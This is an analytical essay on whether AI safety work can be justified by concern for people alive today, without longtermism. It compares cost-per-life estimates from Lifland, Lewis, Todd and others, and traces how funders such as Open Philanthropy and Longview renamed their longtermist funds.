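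Nostalgebraist's larger objection was that the 41% should not motivate anyone. People who die young mostly die of things that kill the young, so a calculation like this will always make buses look important compared with Alzheimer's disease, and that is no reason to worry more about buses. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist replied that a death at 23 takes away far more years of life than a death from Alzheimer's, since someone with Alzheimer's would soon have died of something else. That is a fair answer about how bad early death is, but the 3.7% conveys this better than the 41%, which would rise if the roads became safer.

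He wanted to show that the danger was real for people alive today, and that calling it a longtermist cause made it sound abstract and remote. He did not claim that self-interest justified a career in AI safety, because one person's work hardly changes their own chance of survival. He also did not think a person-affecting view obviously put AI safety first. He expected AI safety to come first if the long-term future counted for two to ten times as much as the present, a far smaller weight than the 10³⁰ that longtermists sometimes use. A reader who cares somewhat about her grandchildren's world might accept such a weight without accepting longtermism.

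### MacAskill's reply

William MacAskill answered Alexander around August, while promoting his book *What We Owe the Future*. He agreed that catastrophic risk deserved far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. He wanted advocates to try both ideas on different audiences, and he leaned towards longtermism, though not strong longtermism, in which he was less confident. He thought that, for now, the two versions implied the same actions in most cases.

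He doubted that existential risk was the easier idea to promote. He cited message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities and noted that many people hate the idea of AI risk, which they associate with technology entrepreneurs or doomsday cults. Since he and most others in the field thought most existential risk came from AI, a pitch about existential risk would in effect be a pitch about AI.

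His main objection was that advocates should promote their goals rather than a particular means, because the best means can change. A war, a new technology or a better forecast might make today's priorities obsolete. People who share the goal will then look for another way to reach it, while people who learned only the means may carry on regardless or give up. One of his examples was campaigners telling people to eat less meat for their health. Some will replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat. Another was the environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s and left their movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

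He predicted three ways in which a movement built on existential risk alone could go wrong:

1. It would neglect other threats to the long-run future, especially lock-in. Developers might succeed in making AI do what they want, and someone might then use it to make poor values permanent. MacAskill thought a large share of the future's expected value could be lost in this way.
2. It would persuade people who are not longtermists that AI matters enormously, and some of them would become accelerationists, who want to build it faster. They might judge the risk small beside what AI could do for them, including "a digital immortality of bliss".
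3. If AI progress slowed sharply over the next ten years and the danger receded, the recruits would drift into other things instead of the next-best longtermist project. The people who had raised the alarm would get a bad reputation.

The two views differ most clearly on lock-in. People alive today might live comfortably under poor values that last a million years, and only someone who cares about what happens after their lifetimes would see a disaster. Bostrom has since made a version of the accelerationist argument in a 2026 paper. The third prediction remains untested because AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected.

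MacAskill advised people to promote whatever they believed most firmly, and he recognised that they would apply this advice differently. He suspected that many were more confident that transformative AI was a huge and neglected issue than they were in longtermism. Nanda was one of them. He already wanted to prevent the deaths of people alive today, so MacAskill's advice gave him no reason to teach longtermism first.

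### Nanda's answer

Nanda replied to MacAskill that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI at some point, and that learning longtermism first doesn't make those arguments easier to accept. Someone who accepts them will seldom need longtermism as well, so teaching it first adds a hurdle. He could think of very few people who believed the standard case about AI but chose to work on another problem because they didn't care about future generations.

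Nanda worried more about people who already accepted the risk. If they heard AI safety described as a philosophical problem about 10³⁰ future people, they might conclude that it was not for them. He wanted a "broad tent" that welcomed people whatever their answer to a contested question in ethics. He also doubted that spreading longtermist values would matter much if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, unless doing so affected the AI's values.

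He conceded that it was probably harder to convince people of AI risk than of longtermism, although he thought people had put less effort into explaining AI risk well. Longtermism might also lead people to AI risk, if those who liked the philosophy made friends in the movement and absorbed the arguments about AI later. His reasoning applied to recruiting people for careers in AI safety more than to changing what society as a whole values.

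How much harm the hurdle does depends on how large the listener thinks the danger is. Nanda was mainly thinking of people who already found the danger substantial, while MacAskill wanted an argument that would still hold if estimates of the danger fell.

### Suspicious convergence

Another commenter under Alexander's post found the agreement between the two views too convenient. Starting to value future generations adds a vast number of people to those one cares about, and the commenter thought it would be odd if this changed nothing about what to do.

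The commenter called this "suspicious convergence", an idea from Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. Eleanor should suspect that he likes opera and has looked for reasons to support it.

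Lewis's case against Oliver is partly statistical. If we score every possible donation once for the arts and once for welfare, the same donation will seldom come top on both, even if the two scores tend to rise together. Some donations do better on one score by sacrificing the other, just as elite runners and throwers train differently although fit people tend to be better at both. Chance also matters, because the top donation on one score has many close rivals, and one of them will probably do better on the other score. A shared winner is less surprising if there are few options, if the two scores are closely linked, or if a few options are far better than the rest.

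AI safety meets some of these conditions. Few known dangers could kill everyone this century, and an event that did would also prevent all future generations, so averting it would greatly benefit both present and future people. Lewis was also much less suspicious of a weaker claim, such as that an option is best by one standard and very good by another. Nanda and Alexander need only this weaker claim to show that a newcomer can support AI safety work without longtermism, though they would need the stronger one to show that she should rank it above every other cause.

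The views also agree at present for a practical reason. A contributor to *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* argued that people and institutions neglect existential risk even by their own short-term standards, which leaves cheap ways to reduce it that both sides should want. In the contributor's view, once those run out, longtermists will need projects of their own, such as making sure the future is large or that settlers don't spread wild animal suffering to other planets. The contributor guessed that the overlap might last a few decades.

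While estimates of the risk remain high and good projects remain cheap, leaving out longtermism changes little about whether to work on AI safety, but it can change which work to choose. The commenter who raised the objection listed shelters for survivors, better institutions and money invested for later use as things a longtermist would value more highly. Another commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that longtermists need the risk to fall to a low level and stay there, because a valuable future could still be lost a few centuries later. Someone concerned with her own lifetime only needs the next several decades to be safe, and might have little interest in slow work on international cooperation.

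Nanda had already conceded a related point in February. His pitch might lead people to work on AI and pandemics without teaching them to compare causes and stay ready to switch, which was how the movement had arrived at those problems. He wrote that if early effective altruism had recruited people simply to fight global poverty, it might never have taken up longtermism. A movement built on his pitch might likewise miss the next important cause. He accepted that risk because he thought the two dangers were so large and neglected, and because his proposal covered only introductions. People who became more involved would still learn to compare causes and think for themselves. But a recruit who takes a safety job after one persuasive conversation may not stay in the movement long enough to learn this.

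## Whether AI safety wins on cost per living person saved

A donor with $5,000 to give needs a stricter test than a government agency. US agencies generally value a statistical life at $10 million, according to Gilson, so a measure that saves lives for less than that each can pass an agency's test. GiveWell (2021), which researches charities for donors, put the cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the charity, in its November 2025 update. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarized Jones's paper in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), and a commenter pointed out that such charities save lives for about 1/2,000 of the government's figure. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was addressing policymakers in their own terms and wasn't ranking causes for donors.

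The $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley proposed would, on their cautious inputs, lower a person's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. If we count all eight billion people rather than only Americans, it would save 4.4 million lives in expectation, at about $90,000 each. An American regulator would consider that very good value, but a donor could save about 20 people for the same amount through GiveWell's charities.

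### Lifland's table

Several posts in the 2022 debate claimed or implied that existential risk would still be a priority if future people didn't count. Eli Lifland doubted this, and in August 2022 he roughly estimated the cost of saving one living person through each cause. AI safety was the cheapest at $375, followed by animal welfare at $450 for the equivalent of one human life, biological risk at $1,000, nuclear war at $1,250 and global health at $4,500.

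The AI figure starts from an estimate 80,000 Hours had published several years earlier, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland guessed that the spending would need to last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He took the 1% to mean one hundredth of the existing risk, so Ord's 10% would fall to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save an expected eight million lives, at $375 each. If 80,000 Hours had meant a full percentage point, the cost per life would be $37.50.

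The animal figure relies on an estimate that welfare campaigns do about ten times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. That estimate weights animals by neuron count, which one commenter considered close to the most pessimistic plausible assumption. Another pointed out that farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so a campaign that changes farming practices mostly helps birds that have not hatched yet. A donor who counts only creatures alive today would have to exclude nearly all the birds the campaign helps.

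Lifland also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 for existential risk in general. A commenter objected that this was the price a proposed fund hoped to pay, and that nobody had shown that projects were available at that price.

### Pandemics and nuclear war on equal terms

For biological risk, Lifland started from an estimate that $250 billion would remove one hundredth of the risk. With Ord's 3% risk for the century, that would save 2.4 million lives at about $104,000 each. The source described its estimate as conservative, so Lifland supposed real projects might be 10 to 100 times more cost-effective. He chose 100, partly because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics.

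For nuclear war, he meant to assume that spending would be as effective as it is against biological risk. But he put the cost of removing one hundredth of the danger at $25 billion, which is only 10 times more favourable than the source estimate. With a 40% chance of a war that kills five billion people, removing one hundredth of the danger would save an expected 20 million lives, at $1,250 each.

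| Cause | Lifland's figure | Both source estimates improved 10 times | Both improved 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $375 | $375 | $375 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $1,250 | $125 |
| Global health | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

If both dangers get the factor of 100, preventing nuclear war costs a third as much per life saved as AI safety. If both get the factor of 10, work on biological risk costs more per life saved than malaria nets.

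The nuclear figure also has an error in the other direction. Lifland's 40% is a rough middle value for the chance of any nuclear war in the next hundred years, but the five billion deaths are an estimate for a full-scale war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale war at 5%. With his 5% and the factor of 100, nuclear work costs $1,000 a life, and AI safety is again cheaper per life saved.

The four cheapest causes in Lifland's list differ in cost by a factor of about three. His decisions about how much to improve on a source's figure change the estimate for a single cause by a factor of 10 or 100, so a donor can't use the list to pick the best of the four. The 12-fold gap between AI safety and global health is not much more reliable. Lifland treated causes within a factor of 10 to 100 as approximately equal, and concluded only that existential risk was not clearly the best cause unless future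 people counted.

Some people with influence over funding agreed. Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, thought the available grants would reduce AI risk by substantially less than 80,000 Hours had assumed. He said AI safety might be more cost-effective than bed nets only if future people were counted, though perhaps it could save lives for less than the value governments place on a life without counting them. Lifland had heard much more optimistic estimates from people working on AI risk but discounted them because believing in their work helps people keep going.

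### Lewis's estimate

Gregory Lewis made a much less favourable estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He assumed a world population of 7.6 billion, with an average of 32.5 years left to live. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 247 billion years of life. He also assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would remove one hundredth of that risk.

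Lewis's model drew its inputs from ranges and gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a spread from $1,500 to $26,000. By comparison, a charity that spends $4,500 to save a two-year-old who then lives another 58 years spends about $78 per year of life saved. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk was a good buy compared with extra healthcare spending in rich countries. He also concluded that it was unlikely to be the best buy for someone who counts only living people, and that we should be suspicious if it were.

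Lewis and Lifland both assume that their projects would remove one hundredth of the risk. Over a century, Lewis's project costs $100 billion and lowers a 1% risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which saves 760,000 people at about $130,000 each. That is about 350 times Lifland's cost per person saved from AI. Lifland's higher risk estimate accounts for a factor of 10, and his cheaper project for a factor of 33. Both differences are about facts rather than ethics. Lewis expected this, writing that people who found his numbers far too high or too low would mostly be disagreeing about facts. He thought his numbers were conservative, and they look more so now because his 1% covered every cause of extinction.

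### The first billion and the next hundred

These calculations use a programme's average cost per life saved, but a new donation funds whatever the programme does next. GiveWell gives an example with malaria nets. Suppose $1 million buys nets for the worst-affected areas and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million buys nets for areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but anyone who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life.

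Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the same point about existential risk in a comment on Lifland's post. By his calculation, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save living people more cheaply than GiveWell's charities do if it cost less than $234 billion. At GiveWell's current prices, the threshold is $280 billion to $440 billion. The world was spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities, and Todd thought $234 billion could probably lower Ord's one-in-six risk by a percentage point. The first point might cost only $10 billion, which would be about 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. The next might cost $100 billion or more, which would eliminate most of that advantage.

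Todd expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the following decades, so a new donation would do perhaps 10 to 100 times less good than one in the first billion. If Lifland's $375 rises by the same factor, it becomes $3,750 to $37,500, which ranges from near GiveWell's cost to far above it. Todd thought that someone who cared only about the near term could easily prefer malaria nets. Making existential risk the top priority probably required valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, which is still far short of strong longtermism.

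Lifland was less sure that the first billion had been so productive. AI safety had no settled methods, so there might be no easy early gains, and he could not tell whether past efforts other than building the field had helped at all.

The cost of saving a life through global health programmes also changes. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, and it expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time. Other health programmes may save lives for less. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, raised about $3 billion less than it needed for 2026–2030, and its chief executive said that each missing $1.5 billion compromised its ability to save 1.1 million lives, which works out to about $1,400 a life.

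### Who would use such a table

Alexander, whose post Lifland was partly answering, replied that the exercise might be irrelevant to any real question. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't decide by cost per life. The effective altruism movement wasn't allocating money by cost per life either, since it was spending more on global health than on AI risk and animal welfare combined. A perfectly consistent philosopher would first have to settle stranger questions, such as whether an AI catastrophe that ended all animal suffering would be bad at all. Alexander's own longtermism amounted to a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths.

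Lifland answered that the table mattered for people the movement hoped to recruit. He said that if that feeling was a large part of why advocates cared so much about extinction, they should say so, and not tell recruits that saving living people was enough to justify the choice. That seems right for someone choosing a career, and it also applies to large funders, who do make this comparison. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, makes grants for AI safety and about a dozen other causes, according to the July 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*.

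Howie Lempel, then at 80,000 Hours, had offered a quick way for people to check their motives by asking what they would work on if they knew the world would end in 1,000 years. He said on Twitter that he would probably choose global poverty or animal welfare. An AI catastrophe in that world would still kill everyone alive today, so the present-people argument would be just as strong. Someone who would change jobs anyway must be giving weight to people who would live after that date, or have some other reason.

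Lifland read the tweet as a sign that Lempel thought existential risk very hard to reduce, since 1,000 years still contain more than ten generations. Lempel replied that he had put little effort into the tweet and wasn't sure he still agreed with it. The coming generations might be far larger than ours, especially if they included digital minds. He was more comfortable saying that he probably wouldn't work on existential risk if the future would hold only about ten times as many beings as are alive today. He also found poverty and animal welfare more motivating, had experience better suited to them, and thought the best health projects probably beat GiveWell's charities. He was describing what he would do rather than what he ought to do, so the test is better at revealing a person's reasons than at measuring how much good safety work does.

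### Estimates from 2026

A contributor to *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* argued that nobody could estimate the effect of a $10 million donation on extinction risk with anything close to GiveWell's rigour, because some of the inputs would have to be made up. Readers would dispute those inputs, and changing them would radically change the answer. The contributor still wanted more people to try, and several people did so in 2026.

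*Introducing Impact List* (July 2026) describes a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. Under the site's default assumptions, AI existential risk is the most cost-effective of 28 causes, at about $137 a life. That figure includes many people not yet born, because the assumptions cover the next hundred years. The site also estimates that cutting AI risk by one in a million costs $1.2 million, compared with Alexander's break-even price of $30 million. Such a cut would save 8,000 living people in expectation, at $150 each. The site's creator relied heavily on language models for the research and doesn't yet distinguish between average and marginal donations, so the estimates don't account for Todd's objection.

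*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (April 2026) estimates the value of a researcher's time. Its low case counts only living people. It assumes that they have about 40 years left to live and that extinction would come in 30 years, so each would lose about 10. It gives the field a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%, after 20 years of work by 10,000 researchers. Each year of a researcher's work then saves about 40 years of life, or one person. That is slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to charity, which saves 1.2 lives on the figure the author uses.

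The median case is about 24,000 times better. It includes some future people, but they add only about a fifth to the total. The largest change is that it assumes the research has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%, rather than a 1% chance of reducing it by 1%. This alone multiplies the result by 250.

In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a first-year university student calculated that one more junior researcher does as much good as giving GiveWell $5.1 million a year. That figure counts about 90 billion people, most of them unborn. Counting only the living would reduce it to around $450,000 a year. The student also misreported the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe as 0.75% instead of 25%. Correcting that would raise the figure for living people to about $15 million a year. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration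 of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The post adds a consideration that Lifland left out. If AI soon cures malaria, a child saved by a donation today might have survived without it until the cure arrived. If AI soon kills everyone, the donation gives the child only a few more years. The student estimated that these possibilities reduce the value of a GiveWell donation by about a quarter. The reduction would be larger with shorter timelines or a higher risk.

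### The calculation with current figures

Lifland's method comes down to one formula:

cost per life = extra spending ÷ (people alive × AI risk × share of the risk removed)

AI safety nonprofits now spend around $1 billion a year, so doubling that for ten years would cost an extra $10 billion. If that money removes one hundredth of a 10% risk, as Lifland assumed $3 billion would, the cost per life saved rises from $375 to $1,250. The risk estimate might also need updating. The median in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders was 25%, which would bring the cost down to $500 per life, close to the original $375.

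The table varies the risk and the share of it that $10 billion removes. The two lowest risk figures, 0.38% and 3%, are superforecasters' and subject experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, taken from a forecasting tournament cited in the student's post. The 5% share is what the student assumed each doubling of research effort would remove. The 0.1% share is Lifland's 1% after a tenfold fall in returns, the smallest drop in Todd's range.

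| Share of the risk removed | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 3% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6,600 | $830 | $250 | $100 |
| 1% | $33,000 | $4,200 | $1,250 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $329,000 | $42,000 | $12,500 | $5,000 |

AI safety clearly beats GiveWell's $3,500 to $5,500 in five of the twelve cells and roughly matches it in two. The superforecasters' column is the easiest to discount because they have badly underestimated AI progress, though they could still be right about the danger. The 25% estimate is too high for this purpose because it also covers disempowerment. One forum commenter guessed that only a tenth of AI existential catastrophes would kill everyone. If so, every cost based on a risk of existential catastrophe rises tenfold.

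For anyone who already thinks the danger is substantial, the result depends on the share of the risk removed. At a 10% risk, $10 billion has to remove about one part in 360 of it to match GiveWell. The student's post notes that nobody has ever measured the effect of safety research, and a forum commenter suggested the figure of 5% per doubling. Safety research may not even reduce the risk. Another commenter believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development.

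Funding is also growing quickly. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models what could happen once the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn their company stakes into donations. In its central scenario, yearly funding for AI safety, defined more narrowly than in the $1 billion figure, rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. The field could use only about $0.92 billion of that well, and could not absorb the full amount until 2033. If that happens, an ordinary donor's contribution in 2028 would add to money the field could not yet use, and a donor who counts only living people should probably buy malaria nets instead, unless she knows of a good project that the large funders have missed.

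## How funders and career organisations dropped the word longtermism

Until 2023 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, made its AI grants from a portfolio called Longtermism. By the end of that year it had dropped the word, and so had a fund that collected money from smaller donors. Claire Zabel's *EA and Longtermism* (2023), which she wrote in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat, gives reasons for such a change. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded efforts to recruit people to longtermist work, but she was giving her own view, not her employer's.

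### Zabel's reasons

Her full title calls effective altruism and longtermism "not a crux for saving the world", meaning that someone could reject both and still have good reason to work on existential risk. She wanted recruiters to talk more about the dangers and the technology behind them, and less about moral philosophy. Nanda and Alexander had argued much the same, but Zabel was thinking of people who nod along to effective altruism and then do something more exciting. They may find the ideas too utilitarian, or have no wish to be do-gooders. Zabel also thought the word longtermism was misleading if the technology was imminent, because it brings to mind sustainability and far-off problems.

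She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up in 2022 with no memories and then hearing that an existential catastrophe might be close. She doubted they would think the best way to get help was to teach people a theory about the distant future. She suspected they favoured this older approach because it had worked on them, attracted people whose company they enjoyed, and rewarded a talent for philosophy. The approach had made more sense ten years earlier, when the dangers seemed further off. Since then, AI had improved quickly, and respected institutions had coped with Covid-19 worse than many people expected.

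Zabel also worried about honesty. Recruiters introduced newcomers to a broad movement for doing good while expecting, with fairly high confidence, that they would end up working on a few specific dangers. Some newcomers were surprised and disappointed when they found this out. A label that named the danger would make this clear from the start.

The main evidence against Zabel's proposal came from her own experience. She knew relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or pandemics who had come in because of the risk alone, and a surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. When she published the memo, she added that this had seemed truer in 2022 than in 2023. Her observation shows that the older approach worked, but not whether it works better than the alternative, because recruiters had used it for most of a decade and few people had heard the other.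 Zabel wanted to keep the older approach, but proposed moving a medium-sized share of recruiting effort elsewhere for a few years and trying many different messages.

Some commenters doubted that the new message would keep people involved for long. Nick Laing said that lasting movements, such as civil rights, have a rich philosophy behind them. He expected most people who heard about existential risk to agree that it was bad and then do nothing. He suggested testing this by starting a group against existential risk without taking anyone from effective altruism and seeing how it did. Another commenter mostly agreed with Zabel but raised a doubt, partly because people who want grants have little incentive to disagree with a funder in public.

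### The new names of 2023

Open Philanthropy had earlier renamed its other main portfolio for a similar reason. It replaced "near-termist" with "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because the old word gave the inaccurate impression that this work didn't value future generations.

Open Philanthropy's annual review, Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023), still described a Longtermism portfolio in May 2023. By 29 September, Open Philanthropy (2023) was advertising jobs on its Global Catastrophic Risks teams. According to Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, the new name reflects the view that these risks "aren't only relevant in the long term" and could threaten many people's lives in the near future, and it also pairs better with Global Health and Wellbeing. The portfolio continued to fund work on AI and biosecurity, and efforts to recruit people to both.

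The description of Zabel's own team changed more. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022), published in March 2022, describes the team's aim as supporting people well placed to work on longtermist projects, including improving the far future. The team considered committed longtermists' time scarcer than money. Its later page, Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, describes the aim as increasing the number of people "who aim to prevent catastrophic events", meaning events that could endanger billions. Someone who gives no weight to future generations fits the second description much better than the first. If the team used these descriptions to choose whom to support, the new wording changed who could get its help, even though the dangers were the same.

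Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and Giving What We Can, which encourages giving to effective charities, launched a fund for smaller donors in August 2022 and called it the Longtermism Fund. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, they said they expected longtermism to become "significantly more mainstream", with help from MacAskill's forthcoming book. They hoped that, at best, the fund would grow as GiveWell had.

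Fifteen months later, the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend (2023) reports in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that donors heard about the change on 28 November 2023 and that it made no material difference to the fund's grants. The record broadly supports this. In August 2023, the fund supported projects on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons (Longtermism Fund, 2023), and Longview Philanthropy kept all three subjects under the new name. One earlier grant would have fitted the new name less well. The first round, announced in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), gave $30,000 of its $175,000 to a General Longtermism Team at Rethink Priorities.

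Even the wording changed slowly. After the renaming, Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* still described the fund's purpose as safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity". The organisation's later page, *Longview Philanthropy*, refers instead to "global security risks from emerging technologies".

In November 2023, Giving What We Can also started its own Risks and Resilience Fund, which it describes as supporting projects meant to benefit "people living today as well as the long-term future of humanity". It split the fund's money equally between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which was older and had a broadly longtermist remit. A donor who gave for the sake of people living today therefore supported the same grants as a longtermist.

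### Why the names changed when they did

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and his foundation had funded longtermist projects on a large scale. In *New roles on my team*, an Open Philanthropy grant-maker recalled spending the following months working full-time on grants for projects that had lost their funding in the collapse. Anyone raising funds now had a reason to avoid the word "longtermism", which people associated with Bankman-Fried.

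Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had already proposed dropping the word by July 2022, months before the collapse. Organisations decided to act on the idea afterwards. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, and over the next year many people in the field came to expect powerful AI sooner. The effect of the scandal can't be separated from the effect of the technology by dates alone.

In November 2023, Tom Barnes guessed that the changes were almost entirely due to concern about public relations (*Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, 2023). Zabel replied that her own reasons were mostly different. She thought recruiters had kept using words that described their interests badly, out of habit, and she cited her 2022 draft as evidence. Shorter timelines had since made her favour the new words substantially more. Michael Townsend, speaking for Giving What We Can, denied that public relations had driven its choice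 of words. Giving What We Can had stopped handling publicity for the Longtermism Fund so that it could evaluate Longview's grants more independently.

These people's denials aren't conclusive, because their motives are in question. But the public relations theory also assumes that the new words were better for public relations, and nobody had shown that. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, whose message tests MacAskill had cited, knew of no study that directly compared the two approaches, and added that such tests often have surprising results.

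### Changes to grants and advice since 2025

80,000 Hours kept its name but changed its advice, the reverse of what the funders had done. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while also researching careers in many other fields. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AGI because it now thought AGI plausible by 2030. According to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it would do little or no further research on careers unrelated to AI. It would still list such jobs on its job board but set a higher bar for them. Older articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently.

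In the announcement, 80,000 Hours answered the question of whether its values had changed with "No — not at all". It still aimed to do the most good for others "over the long term" and listed concern for future generations among the ideas it still found useful, but it had changed its forecast. A reader who cares only about people alive today could accept much of the resulting advice, but 80,000 Hours did not claim to have adopted that reader's values.

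Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it explained that it now worked with many donors, that people confused it with better-known organisations, and that it no longer published as much about its decisions as the word "open" suggested. None of these reasons concerned longtermism. The recruitment programme's work is now split between two funds, but Coefficient Giving said that its staff and what they worked on hadn't changed. The AI programme had become Navigating Transformative AI in October 2025. The vast majority of its grants still went to reducing catastrophic risk, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), but the new name also covered other work on the arrival of powerful AI.

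Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* now defines a global catastrophic risk more loosely than the 2023 wording did, as one that could do "severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale", such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Such a pandemic might kill far fewer than a billion people. The same fund still pays for projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement.

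Funding has grown a great deal. Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, expected grants for AI and biosecurity to exceed $500 million in 2025, up more than 60% on 2024. In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Shorter timelines had also led its staff to put more effort into seeking out people to fill gaps that applications weren't filling. None of this needed a new moral argument, because a longtermist who expects AI sooner also has reason to spend faster.

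The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing head gave mainly practical reasons. The managers had other work they thought was more valuable, and some of the grants they liked best created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. They chose not to pass on the name because they thought a new team should earn its own reputation.

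Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, does have a narrower remit. For now, EA Funds will support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. The old fund already gave mostly to AI projects, so the practical change is smaller than the formal one. The new fund will also consider work on digital sentience and "flourishing futures", which are subjects a longtermist might choose, but it expects to make few such grants.

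Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund as well, because it decided that running a public fund took too much time away from advising major donors. In four years, under two names, the fund granted a little over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. It operated on a far smaller scale than GiveWell.

The two closures left Giving What We Can's fund without either of its usual recipients. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, and only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready for an evaluation in 2026, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). If the evaluation goes well, more of the money may go to preventing nuclear war, which Shulman and Thornley expected a strong longtermist government to fund less. This change would result from a shortage of evaluated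 funds rather than a decision to give more weight to people alive today.

### What Barnes thought would get lost

Barnes was only mildly against the new wording, and he expected it to have the benefit of bringing more people and money to work on global catastrophes. His first worry was about longtermist projects that don't prevent catastrophes, such as reforming institutions, saving money for later generations to give away, or steering civilisation towards better values. Suppose preventing extinction leads to a future with 1% of its possible value. Raising that to 100% would add 99 times as much value as preventing extinction did, but a donor who thinks only about catastrophes has no reason to try.

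Townsend replied that he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it. But he said Giving What We Can used the phrase "reducing global catastrophic risks" to include donors with different motives, and would happily recommend something that made sense only to a longtermist. Stephen Clare, another commenter, suggested talking about care for future generations, which would keep the idea without the unpopular word.

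Barnes's second worry was that people would reason less well together. He suspected that anyone who counted only present generations could do more good by helping people or animals directly. If so, an altruist who gave up longtermism should switch from work on catastrophes to direct help. Someone who had joined only because of the danger wouldn't switch, much as MacAskill had warned. Barnes also asked why effective altruists still gave to global health if preventing catastrophes was the best way to help people now alive.

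Ian David Moss answered that his organisation, the Effective Institutions Project, had made rough estimates and found preventing catastrophes hard to beat even over ten years. The estimates left out animal welfare, and a donor who relies on them must be comfortable with very uncertain averages. Changing a single guess can shift such estimates a lot, as Lifland's figures for the cost of saving a life had shown, so Barnes's suspicion remains reasonable.

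### Candour

Barnes thought it wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason when your own reason is different and you don't tell them. Whether advocates of AI safety do this depends on what they believe.

Some AI safety researchers are not longtermists. Vanessa, a technical safety researcher, objected to Barnes's talk of public relations because it implied that everyone doing the real work was a longtermist and that the new words were for outsiders. She wasn't a longtermist, and she expected more people like her to join. When Barnes asked whether an impartial donor with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by giving to AI safety than to global health or animal welfare, Vanessa said yes. Nanda was also giving his own reasons when he talked about extinction within his lifetime.

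Others accept longtermism but think the work is justified without it. Zabel took this position in her memo. She thought the danger to people alive today was real and reason enough to act, but she also saw that protecting them might one day conflict with longtermist aims. For instance, the wellbeing of digital minds might come to matter more than keeping AI under control, and colleagues who had joined only to prevent a catastrophe would then be less helpful. She wrote this openly, but a newcomer who heard the short message about survival probably wouldn't have read it.

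Barnes's complaint applies to longtermists who use the present-people argument because it persuades people, while doubting that it is enough. Nobody in the discussion admitted to doing this, and someone who did would sound the same as Zabel to others. Lempel's question about a world that ends in 1,000 years helps to tell them apart.

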